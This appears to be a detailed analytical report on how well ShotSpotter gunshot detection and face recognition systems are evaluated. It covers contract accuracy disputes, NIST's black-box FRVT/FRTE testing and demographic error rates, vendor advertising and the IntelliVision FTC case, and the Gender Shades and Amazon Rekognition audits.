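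Chicago's gunshot detection system issued an alert in about 78 percent of more than 5,000 cases reviewed. The city's contract required it to detect at least 90 percent of outdoor gunfire, except from guns with silencers or small calibres. The monthly rate never reached that level, ranging from about 70 percent in July 2023 to nearly 86 percent in February 2023. The cases without an alert included at least 180 gun homicides and more than 600 non-fatal shootings.

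The matching rule favoured ShotSpotter. The contract required a location within 25 metres, but the journalists accepted alerts up to about 800 metres away, which could easily have been for a different shot. The system sent more than 70,000 alerts in those 20 months, over an area reported as anywhere from 100 to 136 square miles. If the alerts had been spread evenly, and the journalists accepted any alert within an hour before or after a shooting, roughly 5 to 8 percent of shootings would have matched an unrelated alert by chance. The figure would be higher in neighbourhoods with many alerts, where most shootings occur.

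Crime data also make the system look better than it is, because gunfire that it misses and nobody reports never enters the data. Police usually learn about a shooting with a victim from a hospital or a witness even if no sensor detects it, but they may learn about reckless gunfire only from a ShotSpotter alert. The 70 percent detection rate for homicides and non-fatal shootings is therefore probably a better guide than the 78 percent for all cases. The police department's own spreadsheet was less favourable still, with no alert for 41 percent of fatal and non-fatal shootings in the coverage area over almost the same period, though it may have included indoor shootings that the journalists left out.

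Other errors could make the system look worse than it is. The public data don't record silencers, and a wrong time or address in a police report could hide a genuine match. The journalists considered silencers and small calibres unlikely to explain many missed shootings, because criminals rarely use them. They also reported that a company vice president had admitted in internal emails that malfunctioning sensors caused the system to miss a 2022 shooting in which 55 rounds were fired and two men were wounded.

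SoundThinking did not explain the missed shootings when the journalists showed it their findings. In December 2024 its lawyer called the underlying data "highly selective and misleading" and said they did not reflect the city's actual criteria. The lawyer also said the police had never found a breach of contract, even though the city would have gained financially from one. But the police had emailed the company about missed or wrongly located shootings at least 575 times in 2023.

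The formula used to calculate accuracy could explain how the police reported so many errors without finding a breach of contract. The journalists divided the number of shootings with an alert by the number of all shootings they knew about. The company has said that its contracts compare reported errors with the number of alerts. If Chicago's contract did so, about 1,200 missed shootings and 70,000 alerts would give an accuracy of 98 percent, provided nobody reported a false alert. The journalists' calculation is closer to the contract's promise to detect 90 percent of gunfire.

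### Pittsburgh and Fayetteville

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) was more favourable. It concluded that alerts were just as productive as 911 calls, classifying 63 percent of alerts and 61 percent of gunfire calls from 2018 to 2023 as productive. SoundThinking hosts a copy on its website.

The broad "productive" category includes responses that ended with "no report needed", which made up 45 percent of alerts and the same share of 911 calls. Only 16 percent of alerts and 14 percent of calls led to a report, and fewer than 1 percent of either led to an arrest. Police classified 25 percent of alerts as unfounded, compared with 24 percent of calls. If "unfounded" meant there was no gunfire, precision in Pittsburgh was at most 75 percent, but police may also use the word when they find nothing.

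A police department that responds to every 911 call about gunfire already accepts that officers will often find nothing, and on this evidence ShotSpotter alerts were about as likely to have that result. But ShotSpotter also sent police to many more places. There were more than 3,000 alerts in 2021, whereas 911 calls about gunfire had numbered roughly 2,000 per year before the system expanded across the city.

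In *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, a study for Duke University, Gettleman and Kendall (2025) had more detailed records of alerts but almost none of the outcomes of 911 calls. They say the study could not assess the system's accuracy. They counted an alert as confirmed if officers recorded any evidence, victim, witness, arrest or report. By that measure, police confirmed 137 of the 204 alerts that came with a 911 call (67 percent) and 183 of the 771 alerts without one (24 percent).

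Police confirmed 33 percent of alerts in Fayetteville, compared with 13 percent in New York. The higher rate doesn't mean that the system worked better in Fayetteville, because the city used a broader definition of confirmation, under which a case number alone was enough to count an alert as confirmed.

The gap between alerts with and without a call may exist because neighbours are more likely to report long bursts of gunfire, which also leave more casings, or because the alerts without a call include more fireworks. The evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, Gettleman and Kendall's proposal would work: police could give lower priority to alerts for a single shot with no 911 call. This would save officers' time, but the city would lose some of the benefit of detecting unreported gunfire, which the company presents as a main reason to buy the system.

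### Narrowing the range

San Jose, California, published much more informative figures when it tested a rival system from Flock Safety. According to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024), it appeared to be the only US city that required its police to disclose accuracy data for gunshot detection. In the first four months, the system sent 123 alerts. Half were confirmed as gunfire and 34 percent were confirmed as false. After Flock recalibrated its sensors, the share confirmed as gunfire rose to 81 percent.

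| Alerts | Confirmed | False or unfounded | Unresolved | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 (ShotSpotter) | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| San Jose, first four months (Flock) | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
| San Jose, after recalibration (Flock) | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

San Jose's ranges are narrow because its police left few alerts unresolved. They may have investigated more thoroughly than police in New York, or they may have accepted weaker evidence, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the two products. It does show that precision rose in San Jose after recalibration, since even the highest possible precision before was below the lowest possible precision afterwards. However, if Flock achieved this by raising its threshold for sending an alert, the system may also have missed more shootings. The city would need detection rates from before and after the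 change to rule that out.

New York could narrow its range for ShotSpotter's precision by having independent investigators examine a random sample of 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts. They could check cameras, search again in daylight and have experts listen to the recordings without knowing how ShotSpotter had classified them. If they identified every sound in the sample, the city could estimate precision to within about 8 percentage points either way, instead of a range of 82 points. In practice, some sampled alerts would remain unresolved, so the range would be wider, but still far narrower than it is now.

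Test firings avoid this difficulty because the testers know when and where they fired. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes a June 1997 test of an early version of ShotSpotter in a neighbourhood of Redwood City, California. The neighbourhood covered about one square mile and had eight sensors. Researchers randomly chose 32 firing locations and the weapons and number of rounds used at each. The system detected nearly 80 percent of the shots, including 90 percent of shotgun rounds, 77 percent of pistol rounds and 63 percent of assault rifle rounds.

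These results are a poor guide to the current system, which has a different design and adds human reviewers. The researchers also fired blanks, which sound different from live rounds, and they expected the system to do better with real ammunition, according to *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024). But the test was still well designed, because the researchers chose the locations at random, so the vendor couldn't limit the test to streets where its sensors worked well.

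ShotSpotter has carried out its own live-fire tests. Police in Pittsburgh fired the shots for one series in December 2018, and the company released audio and other data from it, which Calhoun describes in *ShotSpotter Sample Live Fire Test Data*. Matthews and colleagues' complaint about missing validation tests therefore doesn't hold for every city. The published analysis, *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), found that the system could locate 96 percent of shots to within 15 metres when at least six sensors contributed. This is a good result for location, but the analysis doesn't measure the detection rate, because it starts with shots that enough sensors had already picked up, or the false positive rate, because it covers only gunshots.

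A fuller test would mix live rounds with fireworks and other bangs at random places and times, without the company's reviewers knowing that a test was under way. This would not directly measure the system's precision in a city, which also depends on how many fireworks and backfires the city has for each gunshot. A city would need test firings to find out what the system misses, and a sample of alerts from normal use to find out how many are false.

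### Effects on policing and crime

With a grant from the National Institute of Justice, Piza and colleagues studied ShotSpotter's effects on policing and crime in Kansas City and Chicago, using data up to the end of 2019. They called their project the largest on gunshot detection to date.

The researchers compared the streets with sensors to other streets in the same city, weighted so that their combined crime trends matched those of the sensor streets before installation. If crime later fell further in the streets with sensors, the system might be the reason. This method is more convincing than just comparing crime before and after installation, because it accounts for changes that affect the whole city. It can't account for other changes that happened only in the streets with sensors.

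In Kansas City, police collected 30 percent more ballistic evidence in the area covered by gunshot detection than in the comparison area. There were 22 percent fewer calls to report gunfire, but shootings, gun robberies and gun assaults did not change. In Chicago, police were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in the covered area. The system did not change the share of shootings that police solved in either city.

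The Chicago estimates show more violence in the covered areas, with on average 15.6 more fatal shootings, 77.5 more non-fatal shootings and 115 more gun assaults and robberies over the period. Piza interprets this as a failure to reduce violence and does not argue that the sensors caused the additional violence. That interpretation is sensible because the comparison would make the system look harmful if violence was getting worse in the districts that received sensors for reasons that earlier trends did not capture.

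The study also found that Kansas City police were 18 percent more likely to classify a report of gunfire as unfounded if it came from the area ShotSpotter covered. Piza suggests that ShotSpotter may sometimes mistake loud noises for gunfire, but says he lacked the data to identify the cause.

A field experiment in Philadelphia, which Piza and colleagues also describe, gives stronger evidence of wasted responses. Researchers assigned gunshot sensors to 17 surveillance camera sites, partly at random, and used another 17 as controls. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259 percent, while confirmed shootings did not rise significantly. The sensors came from a company other than ShotSpotter, so the result shows what can go wrong with the technology but does not measure ShotSpotter's error rate.

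The evidence on police response times is mostly favourable but depends on what researchers measure. Pittsburgh's controller found that officers set off about 63 percent sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, but did not measure when they arrived. In Fayetteville, officers were dispatched 135 seconds faster and arrived about two minutes sooner. Piza and colleagues used vehicle tracking to time the last 500 metres of the journey. For reports of shots fired, alerts saved about two minutes in Kansas City but only ten seconds in Chicago. Officers also stopped closer to the location they were given, which helps only if that location is correct.

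Faster responses to alerts may slow other police work. According to Piza, a study of Chicago by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after ShotSpotter arrived, police took a minute longer to dispatch officers to reports of shots fired and nearly two minutes longer to reach the scene. Officers may have been busy with alerts. Comparing response times for alerts and 911 calls would miss this effect and could even make ShotSpotter look better, because slower responses to calls would widen the gap.

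SoundThinking argues that saving lives matters most, and supports this by saying that ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers reported during the inspector general's study period. The company does not explain how it matched alerts with calls. Police records that Type Investigations and South Side Weekly obtained suggest a much smaller benefit. From December 2020 to May 2024, officers gave aid to 498 gunshot victims after an alert, and only 30 of those cases had no 911 call. The two counts cover different periods, and police may find a victim without giving aid, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. An alert can still help a victim when someone also calls 911, if it arrives a minute or two earlier.

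Piza and colleagues studied 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police and ambulances arrived faster after a gunshot detection alert, and police drove the victim to hospital in 36 percent of those cases, compared with 4 percent after a 911 call. Death rates did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a reduction of a few percentage points, which would save lives in a city with hundreds of shootings a year. Pittsburgh averaged just over 200 gunshot injuries a year before it expanded ShotSpotter in 2018 and 200 afterwards. The city controller had no comparison area and did not report how many victims survived, so these figures don't show whether the system saved lives either.

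### What cities decided

Cities have disagreed about whether this evidence justifies the cost. By September 2024, Atlanta and Portland had declined long-term contracts, and San Diego, Dayton and Charlotte had let theirs end after years of use, according to Type Investigations. Pittsburgh kept expanding its coverage until August 2024, under a contract that ran to the end of 2025 and had grown to about $8.48 million.

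In an audit, New York's comptroller recommended that the NYPD not renew its ShotSpotter contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The NYPD refused, saying that losing the system could endanger the public. The comptroller then declined to register the renewal, but not because of the audit. His office may reject a contract only on procedural grounds, which do not include poor accuracy.

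Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, announced in February 2024 that the city would end its ShotSpotter contract. Piza had presented his results to city officials a couple of weeks earlier, though he says he doesn't know how much they influenced the decision. Johnson had already promised during his campaign to cancel ShotSpotter, and many council members wanted to keep it. The system stopped sending alerts to police that September. Hours before the sensors began to go offline, the mayor's office said it was looking for a replacement that could detect incidents with 95 percent accuracy. Whether a bidder meets that target could depend heavily on how the city defines accuracy and treats alerts that police can't confirm.

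Two years later the city still had no replacement. According to SoundThinking, the City Council voted 43 to 7 on November 18, 2026, for a 30-day deadline, which gives the city until December 18 to award a contract or explain the delay.

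## Federal testing of facial recognition on hidden photographs

NIST has tested face recognition for more than two decades, using government photographs of people whose identities it already knows. Its early tests were occasional. In the *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*, it measured software from 22 organisations in ten countries on data that developers had never seen. NIST now runs the test continuously, and developers from any country can enter for free.

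In 2023 NIST split the FRVT into two programmes. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that works out who is in a photograph, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers other tasks, such as estimating age or spotting doctored images. The rules for taking part stayed the same, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, since updated).

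### How a submission becomes a score

A developer trains its algorithm on its own photographs and compiles the source code into a program that a computer can run but people can't easily read. The program must accept a fixed set of commands that NIST specifies. One command converts a photograph into a template, and another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. In a one-to-many test, the software takes a template and returns a list of candidates from a database. NIST needs only these outputs from the software to count errors, so the developer can keep its source code and training data secret. However, the results don't explain the errors, and NIST (2020) notes that its report on searches does not describe how the algorithms operate.

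According to Grother and colleagues' FAQ for developers, NIST first runs the software on sample images and checks that the output is identical to the developer's. It then measures the software's speed and sends it back if it is too slow. If the software passes both checks, NIST runs the full evaluation on its own computers, using photographs withheld from developers. NIST then publishes the result under the developer's name in a report alongside other developers' results.

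Several rules prevent developers from getting round the test. The software must not adapt to the photographs it processes. NIST says this matches normal use, because vendors almost always ship a fixed algorithm that doesn't learn from customers' data. The software must not contact a server, which might help it or collect the hidden images. If NIST detects an attempt to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Software that can't find a face in a photograph must still produce a template, so a developer can't raise its score by skipping difficult photographs.

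A developer may submit one algorithm every four months. NIST says this limit saves computing time and restricts how quickly developers can tune their software to the test. A developer can do this tuning without seeing the photographs, by comparing its versions' scores on border photographs, for example, and building on the better one, but three attempts a year make the process slow. Developers also agree in advance that NIST may publish the results, so they can't try many versions privately and reveal only the best, as some AI companies have done on public leaderboards.

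### Four error rates

NIST reports separate error rates for comparing two photographs and for searching a database.

| Error rate | Type of test | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | One-to-one | Share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | One-to-one | Share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below the threshold |
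| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | One-to-many | Share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | One-to-many | Share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person, within the number of candidates examined and at or above the threshold |

Raising the threshold lowers both false positive rates and raises both false negative rates, so NIST has to hold one kind of error constant to compare algorithms fairly. In the one-to-one test, the default is a false match rate of one in a million, and the better algorithm misses fewer true matches at that rate.

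One in a million sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it is. But a search compares one face with every face in the database. Suppose the person isn't in a database of *N* photographs, and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match. Then

expected false candidates = *N* × FMR

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

| Photographs in the database | Expected false candidates at an FMR of one in a million | Chance of at least one |
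|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,600,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At this setting, a search of ten million photographs would return about ten innocent people. The best algorithms can do far better with a stricter threshold. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the leading result in 2025 for a database of 1.6 million mugshots was an FPIR of 0.3 percent, with a miss rate of about one in 2,000. Under the simple model above, this FPIR requires a false match rate of about one in 530 million per comparison, which is about 500 times stricter than the one-to-one default.

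The model is only a rough guide, because some search algorithms adjust their scores to the database. NIST has found several whose FPIR hardly changes as the database grows, so NIST measures FPIR directly rather than calculating it from one-to-one results.

Even an FPIR of 0.3 percent can produce mostly false alarms. If 100,000 people a day walked past a camera linked to that database, and only ten of them were in it, the system would raise about 300 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Its precision would be about 3 percent, even if every image were as clear as a mugshot.

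### The 2019 demographic study

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) looked for such differences in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government collections: US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

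The federal testers applied the same threshold to everyone, since nearly all deployers do. Many earlier studies had instead compared groups' miss rates at the same false positive rate, which requires a different threshold for each group and hides any difference in false positives.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons of the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affects these rates. Women's false positive rates were two to five times as high as men's, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. Among the mugshots, rates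 were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians.

In the mugshots, however, Black people had the lowest miss rates of any group, so the same software could miss Black suspects least often yet wrongly match innocent Black people more often than innocent white people. An algorithm that generally gave higher similarity scores to pairs of Black faces would produce both results, but the study did not investigate causes. A claim that a system is "less accurate" for some group therefore means little without the type of error and the task. The well-known Gender Shades study, for example, tested software that guesses a person's sex, not face recognition.

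Grother and colleagues found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms they evaluated. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* instead emphasised that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences. Grother and colleagues had used that word only for false positives in a few one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia and one from NEC that was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. These exceptions show that large gaps aren't inevitable, but a buyer can't assume that its own system is one of them.

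False match rates still differ between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists puts the rate for the leading one-to-one algorithm in March 2025 at about one in 50 for West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat because it takes the two extremes from noisy estimates for narrow groups. But across the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Slides by Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarise a June 2026 talk by NIST's Patrick Grother and give a similar range, from about one in 16,000 to one in 72.

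Brendan Klare, chief scientist of the American vendor ROC, told the federation that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. Operational results could well differ from NIST's, since incorrect labels and different cameras can inflate the measured gap for some countries. But NIST's published measurements deserve more weight, because the federation cites only a personal communication for Klare's figure and he has an interest in the result.

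### Results and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

On 30 March 2026, the best one-to-one algorithm failed to match two mugshots of the same person about once in 500 attempts, when set to falsely match photographs of different people once in a million comparisons. By then developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The trade publication listed QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. Iris ID, a newcomer, ranked 112th on border photographs with a miss rate of 1.08 percent, so a middling rank can still mean a low error rate on these photographs.

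Vendor rankings keep changing. In August, Singal (2026) reported that the gaps between vendors were narrowing (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the upper part of the search rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). A vendor-run comparison would have been unlikely to include such a company or rank it highly. The one-to-one leaders also changed that month, while demographic disparities persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

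The test may be losing its ability to distinguish between the best algorithms on the easiest photographs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones and found mugshot accuracy largely unchanged. Error rates on the harder task of matching visa and border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. *NIST’s Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) showed a related problem in mugshot searches, where some photographs of apparently different people score as high as true matches. Grother suggested that twins might be the cause. Wrong labels could have the same effect, since software that correctly matched two photographs of one person filed under different names would appear to make an error. At this level of accuracy, a police department may learn very little from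 the difference between first and tenth place on mugshots.

NIST suspended testing in summer 2025, until 8 September, to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. That April, Grother had presented plans for the search test, including larger databases and more profile and webcam photographs.

*NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST also set a minimum one-to-one accuracy for new entrants to the search test. NIST had already required developers to show high one-to-one accuracy before they could enter (NIST, 2019). The rule avoids using computing time on poor software, but it also prevents the public from seeing how badly that software performs in a search, which is how police would use it.

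### From the test to a police department

NIST can say with confidence how particular software performed on a particular set of photographs, but a police department needs to know how its own system performs, which can differ from NIST's results in several ways.

The software a customer uses may differ from the software NIST tested. NIST describes the submissions as prototypes from research laboratories, which may not be available as finished products. A vendor could send NIST its best algorithm and sell a smaller or cheaper one, and a black-box test would not reveal this. Even if the vendor sells the version NIST tested, a customer may be running an old one. Grother showed that at a false match rate of one in a million, the miss rate fell from 28 percent for an early submission to under 0.2 percent for recent ones. He listed the use of old algorithms as a risk and advised buyers to write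 regular upgrades into their contracts.

The threshold may also differ. Criminal investigators usually set it to zero, which makes the false positive identification rate (FPIR) 100 percent with any algorithm. An investigator then has to judge the candidates, and the scores are not always useful for this. In NIST's 2019 search test, for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low for the software to separate true matches from false ones.

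Police often search with much worse photographs than those in NIST's demographic study, which used no surveillance or internet images. When the best algorithm for mugshots searched visa photographs for a face from a kiosk camera, its miss rate rose about 18-fold, to roughly one in 30, and images from security cameras are much harder still. Other parts of NIST's programme have used webcam and unposed photographs and video of people who weren't cooperating. But nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with known identities and demographic details, so the size of the demographic gap in police searches remains unknown. The same lack of ground truth makes gunshot detection hard to test.

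The federation also points out that NIST doesn't test the databases that companies supply with their software, some of which hold billions of images from the internet. A group that makes up a larger share of a database will tend to get more false matches, because the database contains more faces similar to theirs. An algorithm with a good NIST score could still perform unevenly across groups when used with such a database.

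Participation is voluntary, and NIST has no scores for companies that stay out. Developers who expect to do badly have the least reason to enter, so the average submission may be better than the average product on the market, although nobody can measure the difference from NIST's results.

Grother and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2019 and advised deployers to test their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had not tested the accuracy of its face recognition system before or after installing it, and had not enforced image quality standards. Staff followed, searched and confronted customers because of false matches.

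### Rankings in advertising and the IntelliVision case

Vendors advertise their NIST results because buyers care about them. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts. But the programme reports so many measures on so many kinds of photograph that several companies can truthfully claim to lead at once.

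ROC (2025) advertised itself as the leading American-made option, a category that excludes the foreign developers near the top of the table. Innovatrics published a chart comparing its results with those of "selected" competitors. The chart showed how often a search failed to rank the right person first, a measure that does not count false candidates returned for people who aren't in the database. It did carry a notice that NIST results are not an endorsement.

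IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in searches of 12 million mugshot identities and in searches that match visa and border photographs. It also claimed a top-tier result for fairness and linked this to compliance with AI regulation. A good fairness result is useful, but it only compares the company with other entrants. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable in any use of biometrics, so a high rank could not establish that a system was fair enough for police work.

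IntelliVision Technologies sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems, and advertised that it had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and performed with no gender or racial bias. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for these claims and that its test results contradicted them. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of December 2023, and their error rates varied with sex and region of birth.

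The FTC also challenged IntelliVision claims that NIST's results could not confirm or refute. The company said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images. The FTC further alleged that the company lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or video. Checking the training data requires the company's records, which a black-box test doesn't provide.

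IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The January 2025 final order bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across demographic groups, and requires competent and reliable testing to support such claims.

The FTC's case against IntelliVision is strong evidence of the programme's value, because the FTC could compare the company's advertisements with test results that identified the company and that it had not produced and could not withdraw. ShotSpotter has no equivalent test, so its critics have had to argue about what unconfirmed alerts mean. But the case also gives vendors of weak software a reason not to submit it, since IntelliVision's own submissions helped to discredit its advertising.

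The tests have also helped developers find faults. Klare told the federation that NIST's demographic results had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. The federation's analysis of successive versions found that some companies had substantially reduced the relative gap in false positives within two or three years, while at others the gap had stayed the same or grown. Incentives may partly explain these results. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a prime incentive for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce misses overall, and that they planned to report results in a way that would push developers to equalise false positive rates.

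Some companies stay out of the testing, and the federation suggests that governments could use procurement rules to encourage or require vendors to take part and publish their results. Police departments could also require a vendor to show that the version it delivers is the version NIST tested.

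## Tests of facial recognition without the vendor's consent and in police use

Outsiders can sometimes test a vendor's face software even if the vendor stays out of NIST's tests. Several companies sell such software as an online service that takes a customer's photograph and returns a label or a list of matches. Anyone with an account can send photographs for which they already know the right answers and count the errors. But outsiders can't test systems that police run on their own equipment unless the police cooperate.

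### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. People with lighter skin made up 80 percent of one standard set of photographs for such tests, a US government collection, and 86 percent of another, Adience.

The researchers built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist sorted the faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They judged each politician's sex from names, titles and appearance.

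In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that each service mislabelled.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
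| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as one minus precision, but this appears to be a mistake. For Microsoft and IBM, the average of the group rates, weighted by group size, equals the overall rate, as it would if each figure were the share of people mislabelled.

The services had overall error rates of 6 to 12 percent, but they got a fifth to a third of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with the half that random guessing would get wrong. Some of the African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, which could have caused part of the gap, so the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. That comparison is rough because only about 27 of the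 South African politicians were lighter-skinned women. The researchers couldn't identify the cause because the vendors did not disclose their training data. They suggested that skin colour might correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data.

Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the vendors tested, but the researchers offered the portraits for download so that others could repeat the test. Raji and Buolamwini repeated it in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They retested the original three companies and added Amazon and Kairos.

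All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Among companies not in that audit, Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5 percent, about as high as the first three companies' error rates the year before.

Public embarrassment probably made the named companies fix their products, since three companies made large gains on the same weak group within months. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The portraits were also public by then, so a company could have tuned its software to them. NIST guards against this by keeping its test photographs hidden.

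### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

Amazon's service, Rekognition, could also match faces, and Amazon marketed that function to police. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test by the ACLU that cost $12.33. The organisation loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every member of Congress, using the default threshold. The service wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to someone who had been arrested.

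At the default threshold, a similarity score of 80 percent, 5 percent of the searches produced a false match. The score does not mean a one-in-five chance of error. Because each search involved 25,000 comparisons, the error rate per comparison was much lower, roughly one false match in 470,000 if comparisons are independent.

Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. About 10 percent of those members were falsely matched, compared with about 4 percent of the others. The numbers are small, and the racial make-up of the arrest photographs, which Snow does not give, could also have skewed the result.

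Amazon objected mainly to the confidence threshold. It first replied that 80 percent was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, The Washington Times (2018) reported. The same day, according to an ACLU timeline, Amazon also said it guided police customers to set 95 percent. The next day it recommended 99 percent, as extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) show. If Amazon gave two figures in two days, its police customers may well have been unsure which to use.

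A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, Amazon's only known police customer at the time, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Deputies received five possible matches for every search and didn't see the confidence scores, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. Amazon's documentation allowed police to set the threshold below 99 percent when they wanted more candidates.

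Amazon was right that the ACLU's result does not show how often Rekognition would err at a 99 percent confidence threshold. But this objection does not defend police use, because the setting police used in Oregon, which always returned five candidates, produced more false ones than the ACLU's setting. Amazon's better argument was that officers review the candidates before acting, which the ACLU's test left out, but neither side measured how well officers do this.

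A second dispute began in January 2019, when Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, replied to Raji and Buolamwini. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS's general manager for AI, Matt Wood, objected that they had tested the wrong function. He said that guessing a person's sex is facial analysis, which uses different technology and training data from matching faces. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, agreed and criticised the press for confusing the two functions.

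This objection applies to anyone who cited the 31 percent figure as the error rate of police searches, but it doesn't affect the finding itself, because Amazon also sold the function that guesses sex. Wood also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, but the 99 percent recommendation he cited was for matching faces in police investigations, not for guessing sex.

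Wood also said that the researchers had used an outdated version. The version was current when they tested it in August 2018, because Amazon didn't release its update until 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018). Amazon promised that the update would guess people's sex more accurately, so the result may no longer have described the product by January. The same would be true of almost any published test of a service that its vendor can change at will.

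AWS also reported two tests of its own. In one, it ran the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant differences in how accurately the software guessed their sex. A test that large would have shown an error rate near 31 percent in any one group, so the update may have largely fixed the problem. But the post gives no error rates, and its ethnic groups each include many skin colours, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead.

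In the other test, AWS compared parliamentary portraits with a million other photographs and got no false matches at a 99 percent threshold. AWS did not report how many true matches the service found at that threshold. Without that number, the result does not show how well the service identifies people, because a threshold too high for any photograph to reach would also give no false matches.

Wood explained that outsiders could not download Rekognition for testing because it runs across many of Amazon's servers. NIST's programme requires software that NIST can run on its own computers. Outsiders could therefore test Rekognition as customers used it only by querying the live service.

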